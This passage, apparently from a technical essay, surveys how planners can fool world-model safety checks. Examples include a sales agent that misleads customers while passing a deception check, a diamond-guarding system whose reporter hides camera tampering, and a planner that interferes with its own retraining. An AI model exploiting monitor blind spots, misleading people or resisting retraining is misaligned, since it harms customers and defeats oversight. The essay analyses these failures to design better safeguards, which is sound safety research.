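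On Wall, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. This rate ranged from 0 to 68% across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and was at least 14% in seven of them. To see why, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from a single round. After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly for the model's error.

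These planners had a goal but no constraint, so exploitation reduced their success rather than their safety. A search for plans with a low predicted risk of harm could go wrong in the same way. Replanning, which the usual benchmarks allow, can also hide the problem. With two plans per problem and searches of only ten rounds, success on Wall was 88%. Replanning helps an agent that has missed a door, but it doesn't undo an injury or a sale made by deception.

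Some evidence points the other way. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether an optimizer that follows the model's gradients exploits the model more than one that samples plans. Every planner's predicted return was too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for thirty-step plans. The paper found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone, and it notes that some optimism is expected from how the value estimate was trained. A gap between predicted and actual returns is therefore not enough to show exploitation. The round-by-round test is stronger evidence because the same search found a working plan and then abandoned it.

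### Exploiting a fault and causing one

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss was normal, but it predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan failed on only 5% of the problems that the search had solved, and overall success rose to 82%.

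The planner exploited this fault but did not cause it. The error was in the data before the planner used the model, so insulating the model from the planner could not have prevented it. Freezing the model removes the planner's incentive to change it, but the result of the check still depends on which plan the planner submits.

The distinction affects what engineers should do when they find a misleading plan that passed. If the agent's own records made the model permissive, retraining on more of them could make matters worse. If the agent only found an existing error, its plans help show what needs correcting. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses plans this way, repeatedly retraining the model on corrected versions of the planner's own trajectories. It notes that planners often propose action sequences unlike any in the training data, and that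 the model makes large errors on them. The retraining extends the range of plans whose outcomes the model can predict, but it also lets the planner influence the data again.

### Treating unfamiliar plans as unsafe

A more cautious approach is to reject plans about which the model is uncertain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why with a simulated car whose world model was trained on no examples of it entering a forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter relying on that prediction would have let the car continue.

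Their filter, UNISafe, adds several small networks that each predict the model's next internal state. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the action as a failure, even if the forecast looks safe. It also learns a fallback policy that steers away from both known failures and uncertain situations. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran 1,000 trials with each filter:

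| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Accounting for uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the filter that covered only known failures. The cruder measure, which didn't separate ignorance from randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left the robot unable to finish in 28% of trials. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. In all these tests, the actions came from a policy or a recording that did not search for gaps in the filter, so a planner that optimized against UNISafe might fail more than 20% of the time.

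The accuracy of an uncertainty estimate depends on what it measures. In the car experiments, a measure that used only the predicted state reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for disagreement about the result of a state and action together. Tian and colleagues similarly found that the future a model predicts for a failing plan usually looks realistic, and that no score they computed from the prediction alone reliably separated failing plans from working ones.

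Networks can also share an error, and their disagreement may not reveal it. *When World Models Lie* describes a car that enters a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. The paper's own filter compares each forecast with the next observation, then judges the next action by the worst state within a certain distance of the forecast. This distance grows after large errors. With this filter, the car turned away in time. Like the run-time monitors discussed earlier, the filter would help with the sales agent only if the company kept observing what customers believed.

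Such pessimism can block more misleading messages, but it also rejects more honest ones. Suppose each misleading message has a 30% chance of causing a false belief, the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the check rejects anything above 20%. Of 1,000 misleading messages, about 23 pass. If the check first adds two standard deviations to every estimate, about 3 in 100,000 pass, and the chance that any of the 1,000 passes is about 3%. But the check now also rejects 16% of the honest messages whose true risk is 5%, compared with 0.1% before.

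The margin protects only against the kind of error engineers sized it for. If the model underestimates the risk of a whole style of message by 20 points, half the misleading messages in that style pass even with the margin. Seo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with UNISafe. They set its threshold using familiar data, so their statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hazards. A model can also still be wrong about familiar situations.

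### Choosing what to ask the model

A plan that breaks a constraint can also pass the check if the planner describes it to the model in too little detail. Suppose there are 100 ways to word a warranty reminder. Five of them mislead 60% of customers, and the rest mislead 2%. If the planner submits "send a warranty reminder", an accurate model returns the average, 4.9%, and the check approves the plan. The agent then sends one of the five misleading versions. The model's prediction was correct for the plan as described, but the check needed a prediction for the exact wording.

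Sometimes the model's design sets the level of detail. The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict one state for every five actions, and many different five-action sequences lead to the same predicted state. On a navigation task, a small network could recover the sum of the five actions almost perfectly from the states before and after them, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average. A check that uses only the predicted states could therefore miss a robot briefly violating a constraint partway through the five actions.

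The planner may also choose how far ahead the model predicts. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the forecast, even if the predictor is perfect. A check likewise misses any harm that occurs after the forecast ends. If the sales agent's forecasts stop on the day of the sale, they will not include the repair that the company refuses in the second year.

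Splitting a plan into pieces can have a similar effect. If each of five messages has an independent 15% chance of causing a false belief, each passes a 20% limit when checked alone. But the chance that at least one of them causes a false belief is 56%, so the five would fail if checked together.

Vesessook and Yang show how much a planner's success can depend on how it queries the model. On a navigation task with a deceptive layout, the best planner that scored plans by a single number computed from the model's internal states succeeded 26.5% of the time, while methods that used intermediate waypoints and a local controller succeeded 78.8% to 92.7%. They measured task success rather than safety, but a check that queries the model badly could fail for the same reason.

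Engineers can take these choices away from the planner by having a separate program write the query. The program can use the exact message that the agent will send, include the messages already sent, and forecast far enough ahead to cover the harms named in the constraint. This takes more computation, and it doesn't work for a conversation planned in advance, because later messages depend on the customer's replies. For those conversations, the program can check each message just before the agent sends it.

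### A planner with its own world model

So far, the planner has had only the official world model to work with. A capable planner may have learned things that this model leaves out. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent's behaviour fully determines an approximate model of its environment, even if nobody gave the agent one.

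The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the rules don't change over time. There must be at least two actions. The agent follows a deterministic policy that can take on many different goals, including chains of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

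√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof recovers the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Say we want to know how likely customers are to misread a phrase. We let the agent choose between two goals: that at most k of the next 100 customers misread it, or that more than k do. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If, as we raise k, it switches from the second goal to the first at about 30, it is acting as if the probability were about 30%.

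For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. For P = 0.01, with the same n and δ, it is at most 0.015. That limit is larger than P itself, so a competent agent may have almost no information about rare events. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer chains of subgoals.

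The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that are good only at goals for the next step, so a planner that is short-sighted enough need not contain a world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that general agents do not perform equally well on everything, and derives guarantees for individual transitions instead.

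The sales agent cannot see what customers believe, so the assumption of full observation fails. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops that assumption and allows random policies, provided δ is below one half. But his goals still refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. He notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. An agent rewarded for sales may therefore learn which words sell without representing the false beliefs that make them work.

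Even so, what the planner has learned can undermine the check. Suppose the official model gives each of 100 phrases a 15% chance of misleading a customer. That average is right, but ten of the phrases mislead 60% of customers and the other ninety mislead 10%. The planner has learned from experience that those ten sell best, so it always chooses one of them. The check approves the phrase based on the 15% forecast, and 60% of customers are misled. The planner doesn't need a long search or a lucky error to do this, because it can use a distinction that the official model lacks. The forecast is right on average across all 100 phrases but far too low for the ones the planner chooses.

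The engineers could notice this if the agent keeps choosing the same ten phrases when the official model rates all 100 equally. They could then survey the customers who received those phrases. They could also make the agent choose at random among phrases that the official model rates equally, which would bring the rate of misreading back to 15%. But the company would also lose some honest sales skill, since the agent may have learned that certain phrases sell because they are clearer.

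Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an agent's implicit model and using it to make the agent safer. This would be valuable if it worked, because the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. But their method needs an agent that pursues whatever goals its testers set, and an agent trained only to sell may not pursue them. The testers also have to supply the list of states, so the extracted model will leave out customers' beliefs if the list does.

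### Limiting the search and adding a second check

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies by how often the final plan succeeded:

| Remedy | Wall | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% | Not reported |
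| Check that predicted states match the planned actions | 76% | 79% |

Keeping each action within the familiar range had little effect on Cube, because the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. A sales agent could similarly combine two familiar sentences that are harmless separately but together imply a three-year warranty. An effective limit on unfamiliar plans would have to apply to the whole message, and it would then also exclude many new, honest messages.

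The researchers' own remedy was the most successful. It uses a small network to infer actions from the predicted states and penalizes plans when the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. It increased planning time by at most 3.1%. On Wall, the final plan still failed on 10% of the problems that the search had solved, and the method did not significantly improve planners that rarely had this problem. It tests whether a prediction is consistent with the plan, so it would not detect a model that consistently leaves out customers' false beliefs.

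Stopping early requires a way to choose the stopping point. Tian and colleagues chose it by executing plans on about 50 separate problems, which is harmless in a simulator but not with real customers.

Engineers can also limit how much the planner can search for actions that pass the check. In the design that Mootz and colleagues analyse, the planner proposes one action, and a backup policy takes over if the filter refuses it. Engineers can then bound the chance of accepting a hazard, provided that the hazards met in use come from the same pool as those used to set the filter's threshold. A planner that keeps trying until something passes breaks this condition. If the sales agent submits one message a month and the company sends a standard honest message whenever the check refuses it, a 1% miss rate means at most a 1% chance of a misleading message each month, rather than near certainty.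 The chance of at least one misleading message still grows over time, to about 50% after 69 months if the agent proposes a misleading message every month. It would grow faster if the agent learned from its rejections.

Choosing at random among the best approved plans is a milder limit. In the first example, the check approved 1,000 honest messages and ten misleading ones. If the agent picks at random from the top tenth of these, it misleads customers about 10% of the time. A wider pool lowers this risk but also the expected value of the chosen message.

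A second checking model can help much more if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of harmful plans together miss one in 10,000, so the chance that any of 1,000 harmful plans passes falls to about 10%. A third such check lowers it to 0.1%. But if the second check catches only half of what the first misses, the chance with two checks stays above 99%.

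Models trained separately can still fail together, which is the common-mode failure that Wang and colleagues describe. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues tried out different uses for safety labels: training only a classifier that reads the world model's internal state, adjusting the world model too, or training another encoder that works directly from the camera images. At the same permitted miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model discards. For the sales agent, a second check would have a better chance of catching the first one's errors if it were trained on customer surveys, because a check trained on the same sales records would probably share many of those errors.

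## Would an accurate world model preserve what the constraint means?

Suppose the planner can't affect the world model's training, the data or the choice of model, and a separate program writes the planner's queries. Accuracy alone then shapes the world model, so the sales agent's constraint still forbids deception only if accuracy leads to a model with a suitable concept of what customers believe.

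In the original example, the more accurate model preserved the constraint's meaning, because the belief model had a loss of 0.50 and the response model 0.52. But if the company's records end at the sale, modelling beliefs may bring no advantage, and both models could have a loss of 0.50. Comparing losses would then give no basis for choosing between them. The agent stays honest and earns 7 if the belief model is chosen, but misleads customers and earns 10 if the response model is chosen, even though nothing in the training favoured that result.

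### How accuracy can leave the choice open

The argument that accuracy is not enough has four steps:

1. Several ontologies can predict the available data equally well.
2. A loss that measures only predictive accuracy cannot choose between them.
3. Something else therefore decides, such as the prior, the length of each model's description, the architecture or the amount of computation.
4. Nothing ensures that it decides in favour of the concepts that the constraint uses.

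Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. Quine with popularizing this old idea.

Two models can include the same variable but give it different values. Suppose 80% of customers buy after receiving a certain message, and the company records nothing else. In one model, the message misleads 60% of customers, and 90% of the misled and 65% of the others buy. In another, it misleads only 10%, and 90% of the misled and about 79% of the others buy. Both models predict that 80% of customers will buy, so more sales records of the same kind can't show which is right. A check that allows at most 20% of customers to be misled would reject the message under the first model and approve it under the second.

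A preference for short descriptions would settle such ties, but for reasons unrelated to the constraint. If a prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, a belief model 100 bits longer than the response model starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the response model's weight. More data won't close that gap if modeling beliefs doesn't improve any prediction.

If beliefs improve predictions even slightly, enough data will eventually favour the belief model, but this can take a long time. Suppose beliefs matter only when the company refuses a repair in the second year, which happens to one customer in 10,000, and representing them saves one bit on each of those records. The belief model then needs a million records to make up the 100 bits, even though beliefs may be crucial to the constraint.

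Neural networks rarely use an explicit prior of this kind, but limits on their size and training time have a similar effect. A network that is small or trained only briefly may never learn a distinction that reduces the loss so little.

### Concepts that many kinds of evidence share

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it is right, the concepts people use in constraints will also be useful to an accurate model.

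Suppose describing a general concept of belief takes 5,000 bits, and a model without it needs a separate 300-bit rule for each situation where beliefs matter, such as purchases, complaints, reviews and arguments with repair staff. For five situations, the separate rules take only 1,500 bits, far fewer than the concept. For 17 or more, the concept takes fewer bits than the rules. A model trained on a wide range of data would therefore tend to have the concept, whereas one trained only on sales records would not.

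Bengio and colleagues rely on this argument for Scientist AI and call it semantic anchoring. Their predictor has a sentence for the customer's belief from the start, but how it interprets that sentence is an open question. They expect the sentence's meaning to be fixed by everything it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and what people say in different places. A predictor that gave the sentence a different, hidden meaning would need a longer description and would have to predict better to compensate.

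This helps against the narrow concept of belief from earlier, which covers only what customers say outright. A model with that concept cannot easily account for customers who never mentioned their warranty but demand free repairs in the second year. This difficulty counts against the concept only if the data include those repairs or something comparable, so anchoring depends on how much the data cover.

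Bengio and colleagues assume that an accurate world model would preserve what a constraint means, and they think others should test this assumption. They suggest checking whether a predictor's answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X". They define an "accurate" predictor as one that captures the intended meaning of its queries. By that definition, an accurate predictor preserves the meaning of a constraint, but a low training loss alone doesn't show that a predictor is accurate in this sense.

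### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell prove a more exact result. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the observations with its own hidden variables, called latents. The result establishes when Alice can be sure that Bob's latents determine hers, whatever latents he uses.

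Her latent Λ must satisfy two conditions. Under *mediation*, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them. Under *redundancy*, either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's latents also account for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so they must contain any information that both observations carry. That information includes Λ, so his latents must determine Λ.

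The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, nothing about its connection with X₂ remains to be explained. He could likewise use X₂. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, it must follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

The result also holds approximately. Redundancy then requires that little uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing either observation. Suppose half of all customers hold a false belief about their warranty, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given customer holds it. If the customer's written reply shows this with 99% accuracy, about 0.08 bits remain. If a later repair request shows it equally well, and the belief accounts for nearly all of the connection between replies and repair requests, any model that explains that connection must almost determine the belief.

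Purchases are much less informative. If 90% of misled customers and 70% of the others buy, seeing whether a customer bought leaves about 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether they were misled, so redundancy fails. A model that predicts purchases perfectly need not represent the customer's belief in any form.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be worked out from any large enough part of the gas. The colour-only model in the wax experiment, however, failed to represent temperature. The two cases are compatible because a latent is natural only relative to particular observations, and temperature can be worked out from the molecules in a gas but mostly not from colour images of wax.

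Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem doesn't establish how common they are. As evidence that minds do converge on similar concepts, Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have most of the concepts behind words, because they learn words from a handful of examples. They also cite research finding human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks and similar internal representations in different networks. This is reasonable evidence that a model trained on broad data will have some concept of belief, but weaker evidence that the concept will be right in the unusual cases that a planner's search finds.

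### Concepts that include a decision

Deception is a relatively favourable case, because whether a customer believes the warranty lasts three years is a matter of fact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, however, defines harm relative to a default level of welfare. In the earlier example, the misleading message left the customer at 0.4, below a default of 0.5. If the default were 0.4, the same message with the same results would not count as harmful. Changing the default changes none of the world model's predictions, so making those predictions more accurate cannot determine what the default is.

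Coercion has a similar problem. "Sign today or lose your discount" is a threat if the company already owed the customer the discount, and an offer if it didn't. Two models can predict the same number of signatures while representing what the company owed its customers differently. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument for accuracy to claims that are determinately true or false, and they say that Scientist AI is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth. People therefore have to choose and write down the baselines in constraints on harm and coercion.

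### Getting a model to report what it represents

A world model might represent everything needed to check the constraint, but in a form that the check cannot use. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

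The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The engineers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the model's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

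Two very different reporters have the same training loss on those cases, because both answer correctly whenever people can tell what happened. The direct translator puts what the model represents about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. When people can't detect the tampering, only the direct translator reports it. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

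Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better training data. A person could secretly plan the tampering and label the result, which would expose a reporter that only imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough viewer would pass and still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network may uncover facts with less effort than it takes to explain them. People could also adopt the world model that predicts best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber".

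They also consider penalizing reporters for complexity, since translating a concept seems simpler than simulating a person. However, the translation becomes more complex as the predictor moves further from human concepts, while simulating a person does not. Penalizing computation faces a similar objection, but they consider it more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

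Comparing answers across cases could also help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describes two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both. One proposal that received an honourable mention was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter's answers might differ between the two worlds because of something other than the diamond, so a difference alone does not show that the reporter is honest.

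One of Christiano and colleagues' examples closely resembles the response model. They imagine an AI that predicts society using unfamiliar principles about "memes and sociology" that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. It could forecast very well what people will say, and it should be possible to translate its principles into predictions about individuals. But training might still produce a reporter that simulates human judgement instead of making that translation.

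These arguments are weaker evidence about what is likely than they may appear, because Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible model that defeats it. They don't claim that ordinary training usually produces human simulators, and they thought mismatched ontologies might account for 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. A forum post, *core assumptions of elk*, argues that the problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. Otherwise nothing would identify the direct translator as the better reporter.

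Recent experiments are somewhat encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true. It reports that these probes generalize reasonably well from limited supervision and may be a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. But researchers need to know the right answers to score a probe, so tests like this can't directly show how well probes work on questions that nobody can check.

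Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by making its predictor reason with explicit sentences, which people can query directly, and by penalizing explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. For beliefs the predictor cannot express in sentences, Bengio and colleagues rely on their safety bound, which has the weakness described earlier if one misunderstood concept can cause all the errors.

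### A vehicle that avoided looking burnt

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when a safety-relevant variable is missing from the observations. Besides the wax experiment, they simulated a vehicle that heats up inside a hot circular area and cools outside it. Its heat must not exceed 0.8. Infrared images show the heat directly, but colour images show burn damage only after the vehicle has left the hot area.

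They trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 4,000 random trajectories, and trained a safety filter with each. When the vehicle started inside the hot area, the filter with infrared images drove it out before it overheated. The colour-only filter stopped the vehicle where it was, which let it overheat but also meant that no image would ever show the damage.

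The colour-only filter avoided predicted images of burning, as it was trained to do. A sales agent whose constraint refers to recorded complaints could similarly prefer customers who will never find out what their warranty covers. The gap between the two models looked small on an ordinary measure, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.927 and 0.967 when predicting safety 16 steps ahead.

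For the wax task, Kim and colleagues also tried using infrared images only during training. They gave a third world model colour images as input but trained it to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. An infrared brightness above 0.75 counts as a violation.

| World model for the wax task | F1 score for predicted safety | Lifted the pan | Average brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
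| Colour only | 0.899 | 15% of trials | 0.587 |
| Colour input, infrared in training | 0.943 | 100% | 0.522 |
| Colour and infrared input | 0.986 | 100% | 0.695 |

The extra training signal was enough for the filter to lift the pan in all 20 trials, although the robot had no infrared camera while it worked. But the colour images carried an estimated 15% of the information about whether the wax was overheating, no more than before. The filter also lifted the pan earlier than the one with infrared input did, and at much more variable temperatures. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to tell how hot the pan was.

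The colour-only filter also usually intervened before the wax overheated. It had learned that the situation was dangerous, but it usually replaced the rejected plan with an action that left the pan on the hotplate. That action was also dangerous, so rejecting the plan was of little use.

### Supplying the concept

Designers can put the concepts they need into the model. They could require the sales agent's world model to have a variable for what each customer believes, as experts would when auditing a guaranteed-safe model. The variable also needs data, because otherwise nothing in training pushes it toward the intended values. The wax robot's model was trained to reconstruct infrared images, which supplied this data, and the sales agent's model could be trained to predict survey answers. If the survey asks a representative sample of customers how long they think their warranty lasts, the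 two models that both predicted sales of 80% no longer fit equally well, because one predicts that 60% of customers are wrong and the other predicts 10%.

This is probably the best remedy when designers know which variable matters and can measure it. Surveys or sensors cost money, and the model loses some accuracy or capacity if the variable doesn't help with other predictions. The remedy doesn't protect a concept that nobody thought to include.

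Another remedy is to train the model to predict human judgements of violation, using messages that reviewers have checked and marked if misleading. This seems to avoid having to define deception, but the model learns what reviewers notice, as a human simulator does. If reviewers miss 100 out of 1,000 misleading messages, a model that correctly identifies all 1,000 disagrees with 100 labels, so training favours a model that copies the reviewers' judgement and disagrees with none. A planner searching for valuable messages will then find some of the 100 misleading ones that both the reviewers and the model approve.

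Correct labels may not be enough either. In the wax experiment, the labels for overheating came from the infrared camera, and Kim and colleagues used errors in predicting them to adjust the entire world model, but the colour-only filter still usually failed. A "safe" or "unsafe" label contains much less information than an infrared image, which may be why reconstructing the images helped more. For the sales agent, asking customers what they believe would likewise give the model more information than asking reviewers whether a message is acceptable.

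### Forbidding plans the model cannot judge

The remaining remedy is the "fail closed" check described earlier, which runs after training and rejects any plan when the world model has no counterpart for a concept in the constraint. When both losses are 0.50, the check doesn't make training any more likely to produce the belief model, but it changes what happens if training produces the response model.

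The table shows what the agent can earn under different rules. The "narrow model" has a belief variable that covers only what customers say outright. The standard message is honest and worth 5. People wrote and approved it in advance, so it does not need to pass the model's check.

| If the model lacks the concept | Belief model | Response model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check finds no violation | 7 | 10 | 10 |
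| The check rejects every plan | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The agent sends the standard message | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| The same, and the concept must also predict survey answers | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Under the original check, the planner gained 3 by moving from the belief model to the response model. The same move loses it 7 if the check rejects every plan, and 2 with the standard message. The planner therefore no longer gains by making the response model more likely. When the two models have equal losses, any weight that coupled training puts on the planner's success now favours the belief model, whereas before it favoured the response model.

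But the planner can still gain 3 from the narrow model. The rule needs a test of whether the belief variable corresponds to the constraint's concept, such as whether it predicts customers' survey answers. If a narrow model fails this test, it counts as lacking the concept, and the agent falls back on the standard message. As with the reviewers, the test's reliability depends on the cases it includes.

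The standard message can also remove the planner's reason to interfere with retraining. In the earlier calculation, retraining had a 10% chance of producing the response model, and the agent could give up 0.5 to make sure that the belief model survived. If a missing concept stops all sales, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and protecting the belief model is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the planner does better by interfering. With the standard message available, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8, which is more than the 6.5 from interfering.

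The main drawback of the rule is that it can block better models. A new world model might model customers so accurately that the honest plan would be worth 9, but spread information about beliefs over thousands of variables that nobody recognizes. The agent has to send the standard message and earns 5 until somebody works out how to translate those variables into beliefs, which may require solving the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe. A company losing 4 a month would be under pressure to accept a poor translation. The agent also cannot reject every plan when no safe fallback exists, as with a pan already on a hotplate.

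Kim and colleagues measured a similar drawback in their rice experiment, where the bottle was sometimes empty and the colour-only model couldn't detect this. They used 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The colour-only filter had to reject any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, compared with 24% for a filter that also had a touch sensor. Both filters allowed 14% of pours with a full bottle, but when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% and the colour-only filter 18%.

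Bengio and colleagues propose a more gradual version of the rule. When a sentence's meaning is uncertain, the predictor should still give the intended meaning some probability, and the uncertainty should make the guardrail stricter. How much stricter depends on how the guardrail combines the possible meanings. Suppose the predictor gives the narrow meaning of "false belief" a probability of 70% and the intended meaning 30%, and a message has a 2% chance of causing a false belief in the narrow sense and a 60% chance in the intended sense. The average risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%, so the message just passes a check with a 20% limit. A check that requires the message to pass under every plausible meaning would reject it, but would also reject a larger number of honest messages.
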